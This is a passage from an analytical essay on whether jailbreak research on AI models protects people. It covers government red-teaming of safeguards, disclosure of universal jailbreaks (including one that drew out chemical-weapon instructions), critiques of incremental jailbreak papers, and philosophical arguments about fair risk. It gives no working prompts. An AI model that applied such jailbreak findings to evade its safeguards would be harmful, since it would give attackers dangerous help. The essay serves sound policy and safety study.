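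Running such a model often takes less computing power than people might expect. In *Small models, big threats* (2026), Puri of RAND examined over 5,000 open models and found that the size needed for a given benchmark score had fallen about tenfold in a year. He then estimated the computing power an attacker would need for disinformation, targeted phishing, voice-cloning fraud and sexual extortion with fake images. For each type of campaign, he took a historical case, divided it into tasks such as writing messages or generating images, and measured what each task required of a chip.

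Nearly all the campaigns could run on consumer hardware. Even the highest estimates would require only ten older data-centre chips, which cost a few thousand dollars in total second-hand. Puri's simulation measured computing power but didn't show that the campaigns would succeed. He acknowledges that nobody has fully established whether models this small are good enough for every task, and that high benchmark scores don't guarantee usefulness.

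These crimes count against the claim that AI misuse mainly serves the powerful. Puri cites a survey by the security company McAfee in which a quarter of US adults had experienced an AI voice scam or knew someone who had. A fraudster with a cheap computer can harm many people who are no poorer than he is, and may never need a jailbreak. Stopping jailbreak research would do little to protect those people, because the models can run on a machine that no developer monitors.

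Open-weight models are a weaker substitute for closed ones when an attack needs the most advanced capabilities. But according to F5 Labs, the capability gap between open and closed models is narrowing, while the security gap stays the same. A skilled or wealthy attacker who can break the best closed model therefore has an advantage mainly until a comparable open-weight model appears. After that, many more people can have the same capability without getting past the closed model's safeguards.

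## Whether jailbreak findings improve protection, and for whom

Finding a jailbreak protects people only once a developer fixes the flaw, and the fix helps little if attackers can get around it the next day. UK AISI has published some of the clearest measurements of whether safeguards are getting stronger. They show a large improvement against biological misuse in some models and much less elsewhere.

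### From ten minutes to seven hours

UK AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* (2025) compares two leading models released six months apart. AISI's specialists tested each model for a universal jailbreak that would get answers to requests about biological misuse. They needed 10 minutes for the first model, because an already public attack worked on it. The second took over seven hours, roughly 40 times as long, and required a new jailbreak.

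The better safeguards delayed the specialists, who still succeeded both times, as they had with every other system whose safeguards they tested. UK AISI adds that its universal jailbreaks reliably produced answers nearly as accurate as those of a similarly capable model with no safeguards.

Expert time is how long specialists work before they have a jailbreak that works on most of the forbidden requests. Davies, who presented the same comparison in his talk, calls it "a pretty rough metric". The 10 minutes, for example, exclude the work of whoever discovered the public attack, so the comparison is partly between copying a jailbreak and inventing one. The second model presumably resisted the attacks that anyone could look up. That is a real gain against people who copy jailbreaks, but a smaller one against specialists, for whom seven hours is a day's work. As with the repaired forum prompt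 earlier, fewer people have access, and those who still have it are the most skilled.

The seven hours are also only the time taken to reach the first success. If the specialists had shared their jailbreak, the next person could have used it much faster, until the developer blocked it. UK AISI expects that a novice would take far longer than its experts to develop a similar attack, but this is a prediction, and the expert figures can't be used to calculate how long anyone else would take.

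Two measurements are weak evidence of a trend. UK AISI doesn't name the models, and if they came from different developers, part of the difference may reflect the developers rather than progress over time. In another comparison, it found a tenfold gap between two developers' recent models. But the attackers were probably improving too. Davies says his team develops more sophisticated attacks whenever defenders make progress. If the team was better by the time of the second test, the 40-fold figure understates how much stronger the safeguards had become.

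Newer figures use different measures, so they aren't directly comparable with the earlier ones. *Path to Astra* (OpenAI, 2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra refused 91.5% of requests in the company's own cyber jailbreak tests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. The share of requests not refused fell by about four-fifths, from 41% to 8.5%. That is a substantial gain, but OpenAI chose the attacks, and a real attacker who gets a refusal will try something else.

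0DIN's count of jailbreaks that work on each new Claude model has fallen, which supports the same conclusion. But Hall treats the 11 that worked on Fable 5 as a minimum, because testing stopped early when Anthropic disabled the model. People had presumably also had more time to find jailbreaks for the older models.

Attack methods have also advanced. In February 2026, UK AISI announced an automated technique that generates universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems. If software can do much of the work of finding jailbreaks, hours of expert time become a less useful measure of how difficult an attack is.

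### How findings became repairs

The most detailed accounts of repairs come from two developers that let government specialists test their safeguards before release. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes a project that began in May 2025 and covered the safeguards against biological misuse in ChatGPT Agent and GPT-5. UK AISI attacked a prototype, OpenAI strengthened it, and UK AISI attacked it again. The two teams met about weekly until GPT-5 came out in August.

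UK AISI sent OpenAI more than a dozen detailed vulnerability reports. In response, OpenAI reconfigured its products where harmful material could get in or out without triggering moderation, corrected faults in how it enforced its policies, and trained some of its classifiers further. It also used a set of UK AISI's universal jailbreaks to measure and improve its monitoring.

OpenAI reports that UK AISI considered the safeguards "substantially strengthened" by the end of testing. Universal attacks on the full system now required sophisticated techniques, and developing one would set off many moderation flags. An ordinary user would probably have lost their account before finishing, but OpenAI had switched off account bans for UK AISI's testers. Measuring how long experts take to develop an attack therefore leaves out part of the protection, since an outside attacker may have to keep opening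 new accounts.

OpenAI also gave the testers access to unreleased safeguards, versions of its models with some guardrails removed, and the written reasoning of the models that monitor for misuse. UK AISI's *How we’re working with frontier AI developers to improve model security* also reports that this access helped the institute's evaluations. A hobbyist with a normal account would have struggled to produce the same findings. The project is good evidence that private testing by trusted specialists leads to fixes, but much weaker evidence for the value of publishing jailbreaks.

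Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes similar work with UK AISI and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). The government teams attacked several early versions of Anthropic's safety classifiers, before and after release, and found a range of flaws. Anthropic patched some individually. One universal jailbreak exposed a more general weakness, so the company restructured its safeguards to deal with every attack of that type. Defenders of jailbreak research need more cases like this, in which a single finding led to protection against attacks that nobody had reported.

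Repairs to safeguards seem to be slower than repairs to ordinary software. CAISI found two software vulnerabilities in ChatGPT Agent and combined them with an attack on the AI, which let it take over a user's session about half the time. OpenAI fixed the vulnerabilities within one business day. The biological safeguards went through about three months of testing and revision. Penligent recounts that UK AISI still found universal jailbreaks for cyber misuse in GPT-5.6 the following year.

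A repair can also disappear when the developer replaces the model. OpenAI tries to prevent this by keeping old jailbreaks and running them against new models, a practice called regression testing. In its safety report on GPT-6 Astra, the company says it tested the model against jailbreaks from earlier testing periods and then ran new automated attacks. If other developers did the same, a jailbreak reported in 2025 could still improve protection years later, after the model it was found in had been retired.

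All these accounts come from organisations with an interest in the result. Developers want to look responsive, and government institutes want to show that their work matters. NIST, the US standards agency that includes CAISI, credits CAISI's research with "concrete security improvements". But the developers give specific examples of what they changed, so it is hard to believe that the findings had no effect. Test results from before and after each repair would show how large the effect was.

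### What caused the improvement

Davies thinks investment by developers did much more than greater capability to make models harder to jailbreak. He recalls that some people expected capability to help because a cleverer model would understand the situation well enough to recognise a harmful request however the user worded it.

The main evidence comes from a public contest that UK AISI ran with Gray Swan, in which people attacked many different models. UK AISI compared how well each model resisted the best attacks with its score on GPQA, a test of difficult science questions. The R² was 0.097, so GPQA scores accounted for less than 10% of the variation in resistance. More capable models were only slightly more robust on average.

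This comparison is limited because GPQA measures only one kind of capability and the models also differed in how much their developers had spent on safeguards. The contest also measured how often attacks succeeded, not how long experts took to find them. Even so, the comparison gives good reason to doubt that capability alone could have raised that time from 10 minutes to seven hours.

Investment in safeguards includes more than jailbreak research, though. UK AISI says the progress followed new safety training, additional real-time monitoring, and more effort to find and quickly repair universal jailbreaks. Of these, only the search for jailbreaks is jailbreak research, although its findings can provide training examples and show whether the monitoring works.

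Developers may have had another reason to spend the money. Bengio and colleagues trace some of the safeguards that developers added in 2025 to tests of whether new models might help novices make biological weapons. Those tests measured what a model could do, so a developer could have acted on them even if no one had reported a jailbreak. Jailbreak research may therefore have influenced how developers spent the money more than whether they spent it.

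Experiments could separate these explanations. To test the effect of capability, a developer could put identical safeguards around a weaker and a stronger model and ask the same attackers to break both. It could then keep the model fixed and change only the safeguards. Anthropic already gives government testers versions of its models that range from unprotected to fully protected, so these comparisons seem practical.

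A developer with 40 reported jailbreaks could measure how much the reports help by building two versions of its safeguards with the same budget, using the reports for one and only general improvements for the other. Attackers who have seen neither version nor the reports would then try to break both. If the version built with the reports takes them much longer to break, the developer learned something general from the reports. If that version resists the 40 known jailbreaks but falls to new ones as quickly as the other version does, each repair mostly protects against one attack. The developer would have to run the test privately, since the version built without the reports would be open to all 40 known jailbreaks.

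The evidence shows that jailbreak findings led to particular repairs, including at least one major redesign. Nobody knows how much of the overall improvement they caused, and until somebody publishes a test of this, the evidence doesn't support the protective view's broader claim.

### Who gets less protection

People threatened by different kinds of misuse get very different amounts of protection from the same model. The five hours Davies gives for biological misuse and the 10 minutes for other harmful requests are for the same model, whose developer had aimed its best safeguards at a narrow set of biological requests. UK AISI adds that a category of requests is easier to block when it has few innocent uses, because a strict safeguard then hinders fewer honest people. Safeguards were uneven even within a category, and models answered some harmful requests without any jailbreak.

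Developers have good reason to start with biology, since a single attack could kill a great many people, rich and poor. But a better biological classifier doesn't protect people from criminals who use the same model for fraud. The claim that repairs protect everyone is therefore more plausible for catastrophes that could reach everyone than for the crimes people are more likely to experience.

The results for Astra suggest that developers have since put more effort into preventing cyber misuse. Stronger safeguards often burden honest users, and Anthropic accepted more false alarms when it widened Fable 5's safety margin. OpenAI says Astra handles unsafe requests better than GPT-5.6 Sol and refuses fewer harmless ones. If independent tests confirm this, developers can sometimes improve protection against attackers without refusing more legitimate requests.

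Protection also depends on which company made the model. Davies compared the latest models from different developers and found that some took about 30 minutes to jailbreak and others about five hours. UK AISI tested them all on biological misuse, so the gap doesn't come from testing some models on an easier subject. The gap is consistent with the large differences in price that FAR.AI found. According to UK AISI, the main reasons for it are how much work a company puts into its defences and which of its models it chooses to protect with the most advanced defences.

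A customer can choose a better-protected model, but a potential victim can't choose which model an attacker uses. Fixing a jailbreak therefore helps potential victims most when no poorly protected model can do the same task. UK AISI expects this situation to be temporary, because developing a model with a given capability gets cheaper over time. In the meantime, strong safeguards on the most capable models can give governments and defenders time to prepare, which UK AISI calls an "adaptation buffer".

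Open-weight models have improved least. UK AISI could break them very quickly compared with well-defended closed models, and about as fast as closed models with weak defences. A user can remove the model's tendency to refuse and switch off any classifier that came with it. Developers might defend against this by leaving dangerous material out of the training data so that the model never learns it. UK AISI describes early evidence that this can work without damaging harmless abilities, but says it is unclear how precise or effective the method is in practice. Developers would have to do it before release, so a jailbreak finding could improve only the next model.

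Language may create another gap. UK AISI suggests that a more capable model could be easier to attack if it understands a language that the weaker system monitoring it doesn't, but gives no success rates. If so, a fix tested only in English may not work in a language with less training data, and researchers who work in other languages could find flaws that English-speaking teams miss. The harm wouldn't be limited to speakers of that language, since an attacker could use the model's answer against anyone.

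### Reports without a repair

Some findings lead to no visible repair. In October 2025 Barton-Cooper reported a universal jailbreak to xAI (now called SpaceXAI), which makes Grok. The company excludes problems with its models from its bounty programme and tells people to send them to a safety email address, which he did. He received only an automated reply, although Barton-Cooper and Gleave write that he had attached screenshots of several extremely harmful answers, including redacted evidence of clear instructions for building a chemical weapon.

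This is the account of the person who sent the report, and it leaves open whether anyone at xAI read his message or whether the company fixed the flaw without telling him. F5 Labs later ranked Grok 4.7 third in its tests, so xAI may have strengthened its safeguards for other reasons. But a researcher who gets no answer has to keep testing the model to find out whether the danger remains, and can't tell whether the report protected anyone.

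Barton-Cooper and Gleave suggest that fear of lawsuits may discourage developers from replying, because a record that they knew about a danger could help someone sue them. They offer no direct evidence that this explains xAI's silence, which could also result from an overworked safety team.

Google says it doesn't run a disclosure programme for jailbreaks because repairing them "requires long-term, cross-disciplinary efforts". Barton-Cooper and Gleave disagree, because some methods let defenders block a whole class of jailbreaks after seeing a few examples. Anthropic's experience gives some support to both sides, since the company could patch some flaws quickly but had to restructure its safeguards to deal with another. Even a repair that takes months can't start until the developer knows about the flaw. When Barton-Cooper and Gleave tried the feedback tools in Google's product, they found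 no place to describe how a jailbreak worked and no way to track a report.

FAR.AI, which Gleave leads, tests models for many leading developers before release. He and Barton-Cooper say that these companies listen to its findings but dispute their severity and decide for themselves when to update their safeguards.

### Papers that report another variant

Developers also can't learn much from a finding that only repeats what they know. In *Do not write that jailbreak paper* (2025), Rando argues that most academic work on jailbreaks does this. He says a typical paper takes a model with a known weakness, slightly changes a known attack and reports a 5% higher success rate. He compares this to researchers' long competition to improve their scores on ImageNet, a collection of labelled pictures. He also points out that people who evaluate safeguards still use one of the early automated attacks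 rather than the marginally better versions that followed.

*Do not write that jailbreak paper* suggests research on buffer overflows as a better example to follow. A buffer overflow is a software flaw in which a program writes more data into a block of memory than the block can hold. After a well-known article on exploiting these flaws, the influential academic papers introduced fundamentally different attacks, or defences that made many attacks harder at once. Academics didn't write hundreds of papers that each added one more example.

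Rando would accept a jailbreak paper at a major conference if it breaks a defence that its makers claim is robust, or finds a weakness that isn't a variation on a known one. He also values work on new kinds of systems, such as agents and models that accept images as well as text. He sees little point in showing that a small change defeats the latest patch, because researchers already know that patches leave the underlying weakness in place. He generally advises against working on new jailbreaks without a very good reason.

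The jailbreak that led Anthropic to restructure its safeguards would easily meet this standard, as would a method that breaks the best-defended systems. Most of the hundreds of combinations that FAR.AI's red-teamer used against Grok and Gemini would not meet it, although together they showed how weak those models' safeguards were. A collection of old attacks can be useful for measuring safeguards even if no single attack is interesting.

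The version on ICLR Blogposts, a site for posts accepted by a machine-learning conference, includes objections that Rando collected from colleagues. The best is that incremental work brings more people into the field and builds knowledge that may eventually lead to a breakthrough. Rando largely agrees, but thinks the same people would usually achieve more on less crowded problems. He also accepts that systems are becoming more robust in practice, but attributes most of the improvement to closed systems with many components. These systems protect users today but make it harder for outsiders to study why models can be jailbroken.

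A practical objection to his advice is that a new variant that works on a public model is dangerous even if it teaches academics nothing, so the developer needs to know about it. OpenAI's regression tests and classifier training both depend on having many known jailbreaks. Similarly, after researchers understood the general problem of buffer overflows, software makers still had to fix each one in their own products, but they could do so from a bug report, without an academic paper about every flaw. A minor variant of a jailbreak may likewise be worth reporting privately and adding to a developer's tests, but publishing the working prompt would help attackers and teach most other defenders very little.

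## Whether unequal access matters apart from total harm

A jailbreak that works on a leading model could be available to a hundred skilled people or to ten thousand people of every kind. Access is more equal in the second case, because neither money nor expertise decides who gets it, but the situation is probably worse. If one person in a hundred would use the jailbreak to hurt somebody, the skilled group contains one attacker and the larger group contains a hundred. The two cases would be equally bad only if the skilled attacker did as much damage as the other hundred combined, which is conceivable for a biological weapon but unlikely for fraud. Anthropic's severity scale reflects a similar judgement, since it scores widely available jailbreaks higher.

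Anyone who thinks inequality itself counts against jailbreak research has to explain why the more equal situation isn't better. Philosophers have long argued about whether equality is valuable in its own right. They mostly wrote about income, health and political standing, so applying their arguments to jailbreaks means extending them to a new subject.

### The levelling-down objection

Parfit distinguishes two reasons for wanting equality in *Equality or Priority?* (1995). Telic egalitarians think it is bad in itself if some people are worse off than others. Deontic egalitarians object to inequality only for some other moral reason, usually that somebody has acted unjustly, as when an official gives his friends more than their share of public money.

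The telic view faces what Parfit calls the Levelling Down Objection. If inequality is bad in itself, removing it by any means must be an improvement in one way. In a world where half the people are blind, blinding the other half would produce equality but help nobody. Telic egalitarians don't have to recommend this, because they can also care about how well off people are, but they must still say the result would be better in one way, which many people find absurd. Parfit thought the objection had "great force" but was not decisive.

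Some moderate egalitarians think a loss of equality never makes an outcome worse overall if it leaves nobody worse off. They prefer a world where half the people are at 100 and half at 200 to one where everyone is at 100. Equality still affects their choices, because they may prefer everyone at 100 to a world where half are at 70 and half at 200. Parfit (2012) later argued that this doesn't answer the objection, because we should also reject a theory that is wrong about which facts make outcomes better or worse.

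Either repairing the flaw or publishing the jailbreak would make harmful access equal. A repair helps the people who might have been attacked, which is reason enough to make it without appealing to equality. It looks like levelling down if we consider only the potential users, because it takes the jailbreak away from those who have it and gives nothing to those who don't. Publishing gives more people access and puts potential victims in more danger. Someone who values equal access for its own sake has to see some good in publishing even if every new user intends to blackmail people.

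The objection applies more directly to protection. Suppose attackers can use a jailbroken model to break into the old computers at a rural clinic, but not the computers at a city hospital. Somebody could equalise the risk by publishing a flaw in the hospital's network, without making anyone at the clinic safer. If unequal protection is bad in itself, publishing the flaw would be an improvement in one way.

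In *Equality, Priority, and the Levelling Down Objection*, Temkin is willing to accept conclusions of this kind. He thinks the objection gets much of its force from a principle he calls the Slogan: one situation can't be worse than another in any respect if it is worse for nobody. His main counterexample is an afterlife in which sinners fare better than saints, but nobody is worse off than they would be under a just arrangement. Most people would still think it bad for mass murderers to do better than the most benign saints, and if they are right, the Slogan is false.

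The economist and philosopher John Broome replied that the injustice is bad for the saints, so the situation is worse for somebody. Temkin then changes the example to a world with only sinners, who all fare far better than they deserve. He still sees an injustice, and it can hardly be bad for the sinners. Broome sees no injustice there. The revised example therefore works only for people who think wrongdoers deserve to fare badly in absolute terms, not just worse than everyone else.

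Temkin rejects the view that one situation can be worse than another in some respect only if it is worse for someone. He holds that a world where only some people are blind is worse in one respect, its inequality, than a world where everyone is. He adds, "Equality is not all that matters. But it matters some."

Temkin's reply supports the distributive objection's concern about unequal protection, but it gives little reason to want harmful access to be equal. Temkin objects to inequality because it is unfair for some people to be worse off than others through no fault or choice of their own. The clinic's patients can make this complaint, since they did nothing to deserve weaker protection. But if it is bad for murderers to fare better than saints, it is hard to see why fairness would require giving a would-be blackmailer a jailbreak.

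### A hundred rich people or a hundred chosen by lot

A hundred specialists and ten thousand people of every kind differ both in number and in who they are. To isolate who they are, suppose that two groups of a hundred people would each do the same total damage with the jailbreak. In one case, it goes to a group who are all rich, and in the other, to a group chosen by lottery from the whole population.

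Parfit notes that when a good can't be divided, justice may require a lottery that gives everyone an equal chance of receiving it. A hospital might use one to allocate the last dose of a scarce drug, since the patients all have a claim to it. A lottery for access to harmful AI capabilities seems fairer than limiting access to people who can jailbreak a model, but Parfit's reasoning doesn't carry over, because nobody has a claim to help with something like blackmail.

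People may have a claim to the jailbreak's legitimate uses, such as checking whether a software flaw is real. A lottery for access would be a poor way to meet that claim, because a hundred people picked at random would probably include few who maintain a hospital's software.

The assumption of equal damage is also artificial. Rich people can hire experts to act on a model's answers and lawyers to deal with the consequences, so they might well do more harm. That would be a good reason to worry about them, but it concerns total harm. To show that unequal access matters for another reason, the objector needs a complaint that still holds when the damage is equal, and the strongest such complaint is about power.

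### Power that nobody uses

The philosopher Philip Pettit defends a republican idea of freedom that goes back to ancient Rome. In *Republican Freedom and Liberal Neutrality*, Moen (2023) summarises it as the view that people are free insofar as no one else has a power of "uncontrolled interference" over them. In an interview with Persuasion, Pettit gives the example of a slave whose master is kind and gullible. The slave can do almost anything he likes, but the Romans would not have called him free, because he still has a master. In *Domination and Subordination*, Pettit (2026) writes that modern versions of this tradition hold that any degree of domination reduces a person's freedom to some extent.

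Suppose an official has a jailbreak that would help him break into a journalist's email, and no court or superior could stop him. He decides not to use it. There is no attack to count, but on Pettit's view the journalist is already less free, because her privacy depends on the official's goodwill.

Anderson, in *What Is the Point of Equality?*, reaches a similar conclusion from the history of egalitarian movements. She argues that these movements opposed hierarchies in which people of higher rank claimed the right to use violence against those below them, exclude them and make them obey. She therefore sees equality as a relationship between people who "do not live at the mercy of others' wills". She thinks equal shares of some good matter mainly because they help to create or sustain that relationship.

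This explains why giving everyone a jailbreak wouldn't create the kind of equality that matters to Anderson. Two neighbours who can each empty the other's bank account have equal shares of a harmful capability, but each is at the other's mercy. Anderson does think people are entitled to whatever capabilities they need to avoid or escape oppressive relationships. For the journalist, those would presumably include a secure phone and a court that will hear her case, but not a jailbreak of her own, since it wouldn't stop the official from reading her email.

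A hundred strangers chosen by lot could also read her email, so she is to some extent in their power too. The rich group is worse because its members may have other power over her. An employer who reads an employee's messages can dismiss her for what he finds, and she may not be able to afford to sue him. A stranger who reads them can embarrass or blackmail her, but has fewer ways to control her life. On this argument, it can be worse for the rich to hold the jailbreak even if both groups do the same damage.

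The argument from domination doesn't support publication, though. If ten thousand people had access instead of a hundred, the journalist would be in the power of far more people.

Someone who cares only about total harm can answer that power matters because of what people do with it and how it affects others. Arneson (1999) gives a similar answer in his reply to Anderson, arguing that whether a relationship counts as oppressive should depend on its effect on people's well-being. If perfectly equal relationships left people with miserable lives that they could have avoided, he would accept some inequality to improve them. He doesn't simply add up harms, though, because he gives extra weight to people who are badly off and counts freedom as part of a good life. Parfit similarly treats being in someone else's power as a bad effect of inequality, which people can oppose without thinking that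 inequality is bad in itself.

This answer covers more of the journalist's situation than a count of attacks does. Total harm includes the chance that the official changes his mind about using his power, or that a less scrupulous person takes over his job. It also includes the stories she drops because she fears surveillance, as some journalists targeted with spyware seem to have feared. The two views differ only if the official's power affects nobody and there is no chance that he or a successor will use it. Lawmakers can't identify such cases in advance, so the two views will usually lead to the same rules.

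Philosophers still disagree about what role freedom from domination should play in deciding what the state should do for its citizens. Pettit's 2026 paper addresses a challenge from Niko Kolodny, who disputes the role that republicans give it. But an objector can worry about concentrated power without settling this disagreement, because both sides can accept that such power is dangerous.

On these grounds, a jailbreak is more worrying the longer it lasts and the less its user is supervised. A secret universal jailbreak that a government keeps for years could give it lasting power over others, whereas a prompt posted on a forum and blocked by the developer within a week would not. A vetted tester may have the same capability as the government, but that power is less arbitrary if contracts, logs and supervisors effectively limit what the tester can do. The same test applies to a developer that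 decides at its own discretion who gets a model with fewer safeguards.

### When it is fair to put someone at risk

Most people affected by a published jailbreak will never be attacked by anyone using it. Publication changes only their chance of being attacked, and it is less obvious when a change in risk wrongs someone than when an attack does.

Hansson (2003), in *Ethical Criteria of Risk Acceptance*, starts from the idea that everyone has a prima facie right not to be exposed to risk. An equitable system of risk-taking can override this right if it works to the exposed person's advantage. In road traffic, for example, drivers endanger one another, but each of them also benefits from being able to drive. A factory that pollutes a village to supply a distant city would fail the test if the villagers got nothing in return, however much the city gained.

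In a hypothetical jailbreak case, 900 customers of a large bank and 100 patients of the rural clinic each have a 2% chance per year of suffering from an AI-assisted crime. Publishing jailbreaks leads to repairs that the bank can use, so its customers' risk falls to 1%. But attackers also use the published prompts against the clinic, and its patients' risk rises to 3%. The expected number of victims falls from 20 to 12 a year. Someone who cares only about total harm would approve, but on Hansson's criterion the patients have a legitimate complaint, because the arrangement makes them less safe.

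Hansson's criterion applies to a system of risk-taking, so defenders of jailbreak research have to show that the practice as a whole benefits the people it puts at risk. That is harder than showing that total harm falls, but it doesn't require every paper to benefit every person. A patient put at risk by one paper might gain from the repairs that followed others. If the practice doesn't benefit the patients, researchers could keep the working prompts private, or someone could help the clinic improve its defences before publication.

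The criterion doesn't specify what the patients' situation should be compared with. They might be slightly safer with full disclosure than with no jailbreak research, but much safer if researchers reported their findings privately. In that case, it is doubtful that full disclosure works to their advantage in the relevant sense. Steigleder notes more generally in *Risk and Rights* that attempts to work out which risks are compatible with people's rights have not got beyond "the stage of philosophical sketches".

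Nobody knows the real percentages either. *Philosophical Perspectives on Risk* argues that a rational decision-maker should allow for the possibility that experts are wrong, and that for a non-expert this possibility may be a dominant part of the risk. The patients have particular reason to worry about expert error, because the experts who judge a jailbreak safe to publish are often the ones who want to publish it.

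### Priority to the badly off

Parfit's alternative to valuing equality, which he calls the Priority View, is that benefiting people matters more the worse off they are. He compares this to how people high on a mountain find it hard to breathe, and would find it just as hard if nobody were lower down. Likewise, on this view, a badly off person's claim to help depends on how badly off they are and would be just as strong if nobody were better off.

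The Priority View therefore avoids the Levelling Down Objection. It gives no reason to expose the city hospital, because that wouldn't help anyone at the clinic. But the view isn't purely about what is good for people. Temkin relays the philosopher Ingmar Persson's point that its supporters usually think the outcome is better if a worse-off person gets a benefit than if someone better off gets one of exactly the same size. So anyone who rejects equality because an outcome can be better only insofar as it is better for people should have doubts about priority too.

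Suppose a fraudster steals £500 from a dentist and £500 from a cleaner. The dentist cancels a weekend away, while the cleaner can't pay the rent. The cleaner suffers the greater harm, and a view based on total harm already counts that difference. On the Priority View, even harms of equal size matter more when they fall on someone worse off. Arneson applies this to losses as well as benefits, so preventing a loss matters more the lower the person's expected lifetime well-being.

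Giving priority to the badly off can change whether a disclosure is acceptable. Suppose a disclosure would prevent 15 units of harm to well-off people and cause 10 units to badly off people. Total harm falls by 5 units. But if harms to the badly off count double, the disclosure causes 20 weighted units and prevents 15. With a weight of 1.4, it causes 14 and is acceptable again. Parfit admits that people have to use their judgement about how much priority to give, so two supporters of the view could disagree about the same disclosure.

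The view gives priority to people who are badly off, even if their bank has excellent security, and gives none to a millionaire with an insecure phone. The argument therefore supports the distributive objection only where the people with weak protection are also poor. This seems likely for the patients of an underfunded clinic, but it has to be shown for each kind of attack.

Arneson would also consider how responsible people are for their situation. He imagines a rescue team that can save only one of three groups: schoolchildren caught in an unexpected blizzard, experienced climbers who knowingly chose a dangerous route, or drunken tourists who ignored warnings. He thinks the children have the strongest claim. By the same reasoning, a company that has ignored security updates for years has a weaker claim to protection than its customers, who couldn't have known about the neglect. But an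 attacker who breaks in may harm both the company and its customers, so publishing a jailbreak is a poor way to punish careless companies.

### Whether to weigh gains against losses at all

Even when the badly off get extra weight, enough small gains to other people can outweigh any loss to them. The encyclopedia entry *Risk Ethics* identifies this as a problem for maximising expected utility, which means choosing the option with the highest average value when outcomes are weighted by their probability. On that approach, a large enough advantage to one person can always justify a disadvantage to another, and taking a serious risk for one's own benefit is morally no different from imposing it on somebody else. Giving enough people a slightly safer chatbot could therefore justify exposing the clinic's patients to grave danger.

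Many people think there are limits on what anyone may do to some people for the benefit of others. Parfit gives the example of killing one person as a means of saving many from a natural disaster. Many believe this is wrong, even though the outcome is worse if more people die. They might appeal to the person's right not to be injured, or to the fact that the killer uses her death as a means.

A researcher who publishes a jailbreak doesn't usually use its victims as a means to an end. The researcher wants the flaw repaired or understood, and publishing would serve that aim just as well if nobody attacked anyone. But if a researcher publishes in the hope that real attacks will embarrass a slow developer into acting, the harm to users is part of the plan, and publishing is much harder to defend.

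An absolute ban on imposing risks without compensation would go too far. Temkin asks whether it would be wrong to imprison an innocent man for five minutes if this were necessary to save a million lives. Likewise, if a jailbreak finding could help prevent a pandemic, it would be strange to forbid publishing it because one person would face a tiny extra risk of fraud.

A more reasonable position is that researchers could compare harms and benefits when choosing between options that leave nobody much worse off, but would need a far stronger justification for an option that puts a particular group in serious danger and gives it nothing in return. This gives the clinic's patients some protection even when many other people would each gain a little from putting them at risk.

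### How far researchers answer for misuse

Attackers are to blame for what they do with a jailbreak, but the researcher who supplied it may also bear some responsibility. Biologists have faced a similar problem for years. In 2001, Australian scientists engineered a strain of mousepox that killed all the vaccinated mice and 60% of the genetically resistant ones. According to *Dual-use decision making*, the work might have helped control plagues of rodents, but someone might also have used it to modify a poxvirus that infects humans.

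The philosophers Seumas Miller and Michael Selgelid wrote about such cases as the dual-use dilemma, which arises when the same research can serve good and bad purposes. *Negotiating the dynamics of uncomfortable knowledge* quotes a statement of the dilemma in which researchers face it "because of the potential actions of others". Researchers therefore have to consider what other people might do with their work, even if their own intentions are good.

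Some scientists respond that judging how knowledge is used is not their job. Douglas (2014), in *The dual-use problem, scientific isolationism and the division of moral labour*, calls this view scientific isolationism. It holds, roughly, that scientists may decide what to study and publish without morally assessing how people are likely to use the results.

Isolationism is hard to defend for jailbreak research, whatever its merits in physics. A physicist may not know what a discovery will lead to, but someone who writes a paper on jailbreaks knows that the technique makes a model help with harmful tasks, and will often mention those tasks to explain why the work is important. They can't say that assessing misuse is somebody else's job. The mousepox work would also have needed considerable adaptation before it could threaten people, whereas a published prompt may be ready to use.

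A researcher's responsibility depends partly on the alternatives. *Awareness of the dual-use dilemma in scientific research* asks scientists to consider whether another approach could achieve similar benefits with less risk. If a success rate and a private report would persuade the developer to act, publishing the working prompt adds danger for little benefit, and the researcher is responsible for that choice. If the developer has ignored several private reports, the researcher has a better case for saying more in public, though not necessarily for including the prompt.

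A researcher's responsibility also depends on what they know about who will get the jailbreak. Someone who sells it to a broker has chosen a buyer who will want the vulnerability to stay unfixed, whereas publishing it at least warns the developer. The buyer's wealth makes the seller more responsible only if it makes serious misuse more likely or easier to hide.

Other people share the responsibility. *Consent and its discontents*, which discusses access to UK Biobank's health data, says that regulators also face the dual-use dilemma if they can intervene in the research. A developer that can repair or withdraw a model presumably does too. But one person's responsibility doesn't shrink just because others share it. The clinic's patients can blame both the developer for ignoring a report and the researcher for publishing the prompt.

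### Which versions of the objection survive

The claim that unequal access to harmful capabilities is bad in itself fails. It implies that giving a jailbreak to more blackmailers would make things better in one way, and it treats people as having a claim to something that nobody should have. Even Temkin's defence of equality gives it little support.

The complaint about lost beneficial use is more reasonable. *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* raises it about assistants in general. If a model refuses a biology student's honest question, the student may lose something valuable, particularly if a richer student can get an answer elsewhere. But the safeguards and access rules cause that loss, and a jailbreak might even reverse it. The complaint is therefore a reason to improve the safeguards or widen legitimate access, not an objection to jailbreak research.

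The objection about concentrated power still applies to selling a lasting jailbreak to powerful buyers, or keeping one secret so that a few people can use it without supervision. It doesn't apply to reporting the flaw to a developer who will repair it, because the repair takes that power away.

The strongest version of the objection concerns unequal protection. On Temkin's, Hansson's or Parfit's view, the clinic's patients can object that jailbreak research puts them at risk while most of the benefit goes to other people. Their complaint doesn't depend on the attacker being rich or skilled, and would be just as strong if the attacker were a teenager with a copied prompt. A researcher could answer it by showing that the repairs reach the clinic in time.

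## How disclosure rules affect protection and access

Whether a jailbreak is fixed in time to prevent harm depends partly on whom the finder tells. If the finder keeps it secret, anyone else who discovers it can still use it, while posting it online alerts the developer and attackers on the same day. Most finders do something in between, and some have signed contracts with a developer that determine whom they may tell.

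### Who learns of a jailbreak, and when

Partial publication is a fourth disclosure rule, alongside secrecy, coordinated disclosure and full disclosure. Many researchers follow it, publishing results or a general description but keeping the working prompt from the public.

| Rule | Who gets the working jailbreak | When | Pressure on the developer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Secrecy | The finder and anyone who rediscovers it | No set date | None, because the developer doesn't know |
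| Coordinated disclosure | The developer, and later perhaps the public | The developer at once, the public after a fix or an agreed period | A deadline, if the finder is free to publish |
| Partial publication | The finder, usually the developer, and readers who can reconstruct it | Skilled readers after some work | Publicity, and the chance that others will work it out |
| Full disclosure | Everyone | At once | Immediate, because attackers can already use it |

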